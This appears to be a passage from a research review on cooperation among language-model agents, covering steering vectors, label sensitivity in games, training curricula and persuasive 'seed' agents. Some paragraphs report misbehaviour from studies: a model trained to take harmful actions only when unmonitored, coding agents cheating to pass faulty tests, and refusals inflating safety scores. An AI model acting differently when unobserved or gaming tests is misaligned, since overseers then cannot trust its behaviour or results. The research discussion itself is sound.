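| Direction | Clamped to −30 | Clamped to +30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original vector** | 0.00 | 0.93 |
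| **Three re-extracted vectors** | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.51 |
| **Random direction A** | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| **Random direction B** | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| **Random direction C** | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so the fact that the random directions' effects differ in sign is not a reason to call them erratic, as the paper does. If we reverse A and C, clamping moves cooperation from 0.11 to 0.79 and from 0.04 to 0.86, nearly as far as the original vector does. The original may differ in that cooperation rises smoothly between the two ends, but these figures don't show whether the same is true of the random directions.

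Another problem is that the re-extracted vectors were nearly identical to each other but almost at right angles to the original, so the same recipe reliably finds a different direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why many vectors can have the same effect. For weak steering, adding a vector v with strength α changes the model's output scores by roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how each part of the activation affects each score. If another vector u has no effect on the scores, then Ju = 0 and J(v + u) = Jv, so adding u changes the steering vector but not the behaviour. Large models have many such directions.

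They also compared two ways of extracting vectors for traits such as formality and politeness, in two small models. The vectors had similar effects even when they pointed in quite different directions. In one case they pointed partly in opposite directions, which suggests that neither had much effect. It is still mathematically true that a vector can change behaviour as intended without being how the model represents the trait.

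### The same vector in four games

If the original vector represented cooperation, it should make a model more cooperative in other games too. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by applying the vector unchanged in three such games.

| Game | Effect of adding the vector |
|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | More cooperation as the strength rises |
| **Stag hunt** | More hunting of hare as the strength rises |
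| **Battle of the sexes** (Bach or Stravinsky with opera and football) | No steady effect, only a shift towards football at strengths that damage the text |
| **Matching pennies** (one player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ) | No reliable effect |

The paper counts the stag hunt as a successful transfer. The vector controls the choice there, and since the stag hunt uses different words, it can't simply be a vector for the word "Defect". But the vector favours hunting hare, which is the safe, less cooperative choice. Concern for the pair's total payoff would favour the stag, as would trust in the partner. A taste for risk doesn't explain the results either, because the vector favours the risky option in the prisoner's dilemma and the safe one in the stag hunt. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling it a cooperation vector.

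In half of the researchers' contrasting prompts, the opponent had kept playing the equilibrium action, and in the other half it had kept playing the alternative. If the original vector came from the same contrast, it may instead represent an opponent's departure from the equilibrium. That departure is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it would be hunting hare in the stag hunt if the researchers used the stag equilibrium as their reference. Nobody has tested this interpretation.

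Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also suggest that their override explains why Sun and Zhang could steer a model towards altruism more easily than away from it. But their own vector reduced cooperation more than it increased it. A strength of −5 almost eliminated cooperation, while +5 raised it only from 0.39 to 0.51.

### Removing the name, the numbers and the words

To find out what triggered the larger models' cooperation, the researchers changed the prompt in steps. They removed the statement about the equilibrium and then the game's name. Next they replaced each payoff x with 2x + 1, which leaves the incentives the same, and finally they renamed the options Circle and Square. The table gives the first player's average cooperation rate when the models gave one-word answers.

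| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **No equilibrium statement** | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| **No name** | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **No name, rescaled payoffs** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **Circle and Square** | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models cooperated steadily under every change tested except replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with new labels. Under the new labels they played an unsteady mixture of the two moves, whereas a model following its own payoff would have switched to defection. Removing the words therefore revealed no hidden skill at the game.

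The 8B model depended on a different part of the prompt. It defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and often cooperated when it didn't, although the incentives were the same. The lens didn't detect this difference. Its final reading stayed between 0.36 and 0.39 in all four versions with the original labels, while actual cooperation ranged from 2% to 100%. The lens prompts began with a history of defection and the games began with none, which may account for some of the gap.

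With Circle and Square, the late rise in cooperation disappeared from the 8B model's readings. The final reading was 0.15, so the model mostly favoured repeating the defection in the history. On these prompts, the familiar words raised the probability of cooperating by just over 20 percentage points.

These tests show that the tendency to cooperate depends on vocabulary, but not whether the vector's effect does too. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered and clamped the model only in the named games. If clamping still moved the choice between Circle and Square, the vector would be acting on something more general than the words that normally trigger cooperation.

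### Forty-eight unfamiliar games

The researchers then generated 48 games with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square. In the six that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B never exceeded 1%.

According to the paper, no model settled on cooperation in any of the six dilemmas under its usual settings. But Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of them. In that dilemma, a player always gains at least 1 point by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives the players 6 and 7 points, compared with 5 and 6 for mutual defection. The model cooperated 31% of the time in another dilemma and hardly at all in the other four. Six dilemmas are too few to tell whether it was responding to the payoffs or to some accident of the layout.

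Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. The researchers also examined the internals of Llama-3-8B on six of the games, and the shape of the readings depended on which label the prompt listed first, not on the type of game.

The larger models' reliance on words may not extend to current models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most of the time in Affonso's neutrally labelled games, where the order of the options also changed randomly between rounds. Reasoning also seems to help. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested recent models on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Models that reasoned first made similar choices across 12 wordings once the payoffs favoured one action. When they had to answer immediately, changing the other player's prize had little effect on two of the three models tested.

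### What happens when one partner defects

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models in the named prisoner's dilemma. Any two of the larger models cooperated throughout. Whenever one player was Llama-3-8B, both ended up defecting almost all the time. The average distance from equilibrium was at most 0.09, so the larger model cooperated in no more than about three of the 50 rounds.

The paper describes this as contagion and warns that a single defector can destroy cooperation in a mixed population. The experiment had only two players at a time, so it can't show whether defection spreads through a population. The result is reassuring for the larger models. They had looked like unconditional cooperators because they had only been paired with cooperators, but they stopped cooperating soon after a partner defected. Their opening move depended on the words, and their later moves also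 depended on the partner. It would be useful to know whether they would resume cooperating with a defector that began to cooperate.

### When steering vectors fail in general

Vectors for other traits are also unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. The vectors made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering could likewise increase cooperation on average while reducing it in many games.

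Steering worked better when the difference between the two activations in each pair of examples pointed in a similar direction across pairs, and when activations with and without the trait overlapped little along the vector. Braun (2025) gives a fuller account of this work in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and argues that vectors fail when a single straight direction is too simple to describe how the model represents a behaviour.

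Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models on 38 datasets and found that the best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = squared length of the steering vector ÷ (spread of activations with the trait + spread without it)

Spread here means the sum of the variances of each number in the activation. In the three-dilemma example from the previous section, the vector (2, −1) has a squared length of 2² + 1² = 5. The spread is about 1.33 for the generous responses and 2.67 for the selfish ones, so the ratio of squared length to total spread is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. Across the models and datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the answers.

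A vector with a high ratio will probably have an effect, but the ratio doesn't identify what the vector represents. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompts, a simple classifier could tell the two types of history apart perfectly at every layer, and the vectors from new sets of prompts agreed almost exactly. Both results suggested that the data were excellent, but these vectors had much less effect than the original when clamped. None of these results showed whether the vectors represented cooperation, the opponent's last moves or a word.

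Multiple-choice tests can also miss the damage steering does to generated text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested steering summaries towards properties such as positive sentiment. Strong steering made the models invent facts that fitted the property and then repeat themselves, though larger models degraded less. Combining moderate steering with a matching prompt gave the best balance of control and quality. For a negotiating agent, invented facts could do more harm than a slightly selfish offer.

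Some vectors carry over well, even from very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a method that adjusts a vector until it makes a chosen answer more or less likely on one prompt. Other researchers had trained the test model to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action in 93.4% of cases where it had behaved well without it. Subtracting the vector made the model choose the harmless action in 83.4% of cases where it had behaved badly.

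Results varied a lot with the training example, and these figures are for the best vector. The setting was also favourable, because training had given the model a single switch between two kinds of behaviour and every question offered two options. Cooperation may have no such switch. The experiment tested the vector in both directions, and this is worth copying because an earlier vector for the same model had produced harmful choices whether the researchers added or subtracted it. That earlier vector therefore didn't represent the difference between harmful and harmless behaviour.

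### What a test must vary

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, separate the features of a decision problem that affect payoffs from everything else about its presentation. They use the payoff features to predict a model's choices under some presentations, then check whether the predictions work under a new one. If the model responds only to incentives, the predictions should work equally well. In seven economic tasks they often worked worse, although they worked better for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, than for the other models.

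Varying z alone is not enough because a model can be perfectly consistent by ignoring the game, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out. A test must also change x and check that the choices change in the right way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with 12 open models by altering familiar games so that the familiar answer was wrong. In one version of the ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. The only model trained to reason was also the only one that consistently rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10.

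The order of the options needs to vary as well. Bin Tareaf found that swapping only the order of the two listed actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Most purely visual changes like this had no significant effect, but an experimenter can't know in advance which ones will matter.

Steering tests are most informative when payoffs and words point to different choices. The table shows the expected effect of adding a supposed cooperation vector if it acts on payoffs and if it acts on words.

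| Game | If the vector acts on incentives | If it acts on words |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma with the usual labels** | More choices of the option that helps the partner | The same |
| **Prisoner's dilemma with the labels swapped** | More choices of the helpful option, now labelled "Defect" | More choices of the selfish option, now labelled "Cooperate" |
| **Prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels** | More choices of the helpful option | No consistent change |
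| **A choice that doesn't affect the partner, with the usual labels** | No change | More choices of "Cooperate" |

The usual experiment covers only the first row, where the two explanations predict the same result. Tests of the other rows should apply the steering vector and random comparison directions with both positive and negative signs, at strengths that leave the text fluent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos already have the vector and the neutral prompts for the third row, so that test would need little more than running them together.

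## Transfer to tasks and partners outside the training games

Most work that companies want agents to do has no payoff table, and an agent's partners may be models that were never trained to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues' agents kept some of their behaviour in other matrix games, but *MoralReason* argues that the training and test games were too similar to show much about generalization. Other experiments have tested transfer further from the training game, by changing the task or placing a trained model among untrained ones.

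### Fewer harmful actions after training on numbers

*Pedagogical Games* reports the most direct test of whether games can teach a model to behave well elsewhere. The researchers used moral rewards to fine-tune a language model on games that contained only numbers and no moral language. The model's harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content then fell by up to 35%. If that is a relative reduction, a model that used to take 20 harmful actions could take as few as 13.

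The effect appeared only when the training used repeated public goods games and the complexity of the environment suited the model's ability. Pairwise games of reciprocity didn't produce it.

The 35% is the largest reduction, not the average. The abstract on the conference website doesn't name the models, environments or control groups. A model that does less of everything also takes fewer harmful actions, so we would want to know whether the trained model still finished its tasks. We would also want results from models trained on the same games with selfish or random rewards, in case the fine-tuning has this effect whatever the reward.

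One possible reason group games transfer when pairwise games don't is that pairwise games let the model use the shortcut of copying its partner's last move. A group of four has no single move to copy, so the model may have to learn how its contribution affects the others. It could still learn another shortcut, such as always naming a large number, but that wouldn't explain why it takes fewer harmful actions in an environment where the choices aren't numbers.

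Another possible explanation is that the test favours agents that are nice to everyone. Reciprocity involves harming defectors, so training on it may teach a model that harm is sometimes right, while a public goods game with a moral reward may teach it to contribute regardless of what the others do. In that case, the training that transfers would also make the model exploitable. Testing the trained model in a group with free riders would help to check this. A two-player public goods game would also be informative, because it removes the group but keeps the sliding scale of contributions.

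The condition about complexity also has a plausible explanation. If a game is too hard, a model's moves are close to random and it learns little from the rewards. A model can get the maximum reward in a game that is too easy by following a fixed habit.

### A curriculum that lowered payoffs

Another experiment with a sequence of games had a much worse result. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play progressively harder games, ending with a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. Groups that played the full sequence earned 27.4% less in this last game than groups that started with it.

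The researchers didn't train the models, though. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 analysed the logs and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers put at the top of the next game's prompts. The experiment therefore shows how bad advice in a prompt can affect a model, and it doesn't contradict the fine-tuning result in *Pedagogical Games*.

The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Each row of the table covers about 30 trials.

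| Games played before the final one | Average payoff in the final game | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 211.7 | |
| **A three-round public goods game** | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| **Two prisoner's dilemmas and the short public goods game, in random order** | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| **The same three games, from simplest to hardest** | 153.6 | −27.4% |

Payoffs varied so much between trials that chance could easily explain the 6% drop. The clear losses came with the two prisoner's dilemmas, one for two players and one for four. Both lasted only three rounds, which leaves little time for cooperation to benefit the players. Madmoun and Lahlou think the agents correctly learned that cooperation fails in such games, then applied that lesson to games where it was no longer true, which they call "learned pessimism". One DeepSeek agent cited the lesson from the four-player dilemma as its reason for defecting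 in the first round of the final game, although that game was longer and allowed punishment.

Backward induction also leads to defection in a ten-round game if the players know when it ends. But the groups without lessons contributed more and earned more, so defecting was bad advice for these players.

The agents also misapplied lessons about punishment. One agent punished a player for contributing 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15, citing what it had learned in the previous stage. Each punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so the group loses 4. Lower payoffs can therefore reflect excessive punishment as well as less cooperation. In this experiment, contributions also collapsed faster in the groups that had received lessons.

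Madmoun and Lahlou blame their choice of games more than the idea of a curriculum. They didn't try starting with games in which cooperation succeeds, using lessons written by people, or fine-tuning. Irrelevant lessons of the same length would have been another useful control, since the full curriculum also gave the agents more text to process.

### Rewarding good behaviour in realistic conversations

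If the choice of game matters this much, it may be better to train on realistic situations. OpenAI tried this in 2026, though with a much broader aim than cooperation. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations that each combined one of 15 good traits with one of 12 domains. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. Each conversation had its own grading criteria, and in this one a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and sets clear conditions for stopping any update it does propose.

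These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's usual mix. A comparison model was trained on the usual mix alone, with the same amount of computing power. On new conversations testing seven of the trained traits, the model trained on these conversations scored an average of 0.61 out of 1, and the comparison model scored 0.41.

The held-out tests were 53 evaluations that other people had built or that OpenAI already used, covering deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and more. The trained model did better on 44 of them, significantly so on 30, and significantly worse on 3. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points across all 53 evaluations and 3.6 points on the 16 based on real user traffic.

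In a second, harder test of transfer, the team limited the special 5% to health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Health conversations don't teach a model how to behave on coding tasks, so it must have learned something more general.

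Exposure to difficult situations didn't help the model enough without a reward for handling them well. One control kept the training conversations and changed only the reward. The model improved on seven of ten held-out evaluations with the original reward, but didn't improve significantly on any when the graders rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead.

Refusals explain some of the gains. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the comparison model. When the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, they still found an average gain of 0.11 across 20 evaluations. The gain averaged about 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measured the trained traits themselves, but only about 0.06 on the other 13. Scores on one deception test and one scheming test hardly changed. An agent that declines to act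 looks safe in many evaluations, but it can't cooperate in a negotiation if it won't take part.

When Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted the models towards bad medical advice, the trained model's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the other model. Instructions to be especially careful still helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't just made the model ignore prompts. The trained model also got less worse after further training on harmful medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning at all, so the beneficial rewards may not explain the difference. Singh found that moral-reward training made a 27-billion-parameter model more robust to hostile role instructions, though still vulnerable to them, and lowered its accuracy on an ethics test by about 11 percentage points.

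Very little of OpenAI's result concerns cooperation. One of the 12 domains is games and interactions between several agents, including negotiation, hidden information and repeated play. If the domains had equal shares, it supplied about 0.4% of the training data. The business and national security domains also involve some bargaining. Among the traits, "universalizable fairness" means considering whether a standard would still look fair if the parties swapped places, and "de-escalatory firmness" means handling conflict without giving in or escalating. De-escalatory firmness is close to what a good response to threats requires, but it isn't one of the seven traits that OpenAI measured separately.

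None of the named held-out tests is a social dilemma. A model could become more honest and cautious without becoming better at reciprocating, and an honest, cautious agent might still be easy to exploit. Following the health experiment, OpenAI could test for both problems by leaving the games domain out of the training data, then having the model play unfamiliar dilemmas against both cooperators and defectors.

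### One trained agent among untrained teammates

A developer can train its own agent but usually not the agents it will meet. Letting the agents communicate may help. In another experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou, allowing each player to send a single word before a stag hunt raised cooperation in groups of four different models from 0% to 48.3%. The stag hunt is a favourable case for communication, since the players only need to reassure each other that they will cooperate.

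In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to spread cooperation through conversation in a real dilemma. Two teams play ten rounds, and in each round both teams choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. These points are multiplied by three in the fifth round, five in the eighth and ten in the tenth. In each round, team members take turns arguing for a move, then decide by majority vote.

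The researchers wanted a "seed", a trained agent that could persuade its teammates to cooperate. Kimi-K2, a large open model that cooperated well in this game, wrote the training examples across 10,000 simulated games. The researchers instructed it to analyse the situation, respond to its teammates' arguments, appeal to the welfare of both teams and always vote to cooperate. They then filtered the examples and used them to train Qwen3-14B through supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. They chose Qwen3-14B because it was the least cooperative of the seven models they compared.

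On stories the seed hadn't seen in training, teams of five untrained Qwen3-14B agents cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one member with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five seeds reached 95.6%. Five agents fine-tuned on general reasoning problems cooperated only 31% of the time.

A seed can raise cooperation through its vote as well as its arguments. To separate these effects, the researchers had the seed announce its vote without giving reasons, and cooperation fell to 38%. So roughly 13 of the 37 percentage points gained came from the seed's presence and vote, and the other 24 from its arguments.

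Larger teams were easier to influence. The table shows cooperation rates for two of the new stories, a trade war and a dispute over computer chips, with five runs of each.

| Team size | Trade war, no seed | Trade war, one seed | Chips, no seed | Chips, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 32% | 36% | 38% | 80% |
| **10** | 40% | 98% | 42% | 100% |
| **15** | 52% | 100% | 60% | 98% |

One vote in fifteen rarely changes a decision, so a seed presumably influenced the larger teams mostly through persuasion. Hsing and colleagues suggest that in larger teams more teammates hear each argument and some then repeat it. The 62.2% is an average, and in the smallest team one seed made almost no difference in the trade war.

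One Qwen seed also raised average cooperation in teams of other models, from 65% to 92% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 41% to 66% with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. When the researchers replaced the seeds in cooperative teams with untrained agents, some of the cooperation survived, falling from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three seeds. But the new members could see the results of earlier play and may just have continued what was working. Starting a new game with agents that had once met a seed would be a better test of whether they had adopted a norm.

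### Persuading a team to be exploited

The seed does not reciprocate defection, as the researchers intended. They filtered out examples containing reasoning about retaliation and gave higher quality scores to agents that kept cooperating after the other team had exploited them. If the seed persuades its own team to cooperate against a team that always defects, its team loses 3 extra points in an ordinary round and 30 in the last one.

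It is hard to tell whether this happened in the main experiments. According to an appendix, the opponent always defected, but the reported scores don't fit. The two teams' combined score could then reach zero only if the seed's team cooperated in every round, yet the paper reports zero for teams that cooperated half the time. The scores make more sense if both teams cooperated at similar rates. If the appendix is right, the main result means that one agent talked its teammates into being exploited more often. A fair test would report results separately for cooperative and defecting opponents. A good seed would argue for cooperation with a cooperative opponent but stop if the opponent was a defector.

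Conversation can spread defection just as well. A seed that Hsing and colleagues trained to argue for defection lowered cooperation in a Llama team from 62% to 13%. Agents in teams may also behave badly when no other agent argues for it. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of coding agents working alone cheated to pass a faulty test, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen any teammate's code. Further tests suggested that the cause was a single line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see.

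### Trading to survive

Hsing and colleagues also tested the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents move around a grid collecting sugar and spice. Each agent needs both to survive. Half use up sugar quickly and half use up spice quickly, so they have reason to trade. They meet in pairs, talk, and agree on an exchange, and then each decides whether to hand over what it promised.

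In the first test, the same prompt gave all 100 agents a selfish, exploitative character. With the untrained model, 21.6% of meetings ended in a completed trade and 13% of agents avoided starvation. With the trained model, these figures were 91.5% and 85%. The task differed greatly from the training, which had included no grid, trading or private conversations, and the prompt discouraged cooperation.

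The trained model may have become more cooperative, or better at closing deals that benefit both sides. An agent that can't trade starves, so a sensible egoist would trade too, and the untrained agents were bad at serving their own interests. The researchers didn't report how the model trained on general reasoning did in this world, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations. A public goods game showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The average contribution of untrained members rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of seeds in the group rose from zero to four.

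In the first Sugarscape test, every agent had the training. The researchers then mixed trained agents, or seeds, with untrained agents with a neutral character. The seeds' prompt also made them altruistic, so the training wasn't the only difference. Untrained agents completed between 76% and 83% of their trades with seeds, but only about a third of their trades with each other, almost the same as in a world without seeds. Even when half the population were seeds, that share rose only from 34.8% to 38.2%. Towards the end of those runs it reached 55.3%, compared with 17.9% at the same stage without seeds. A seed that speaks to a whole team can change a vote within one round, but in Sugarscape it has to reach the others one at a time, and many of them starve first.
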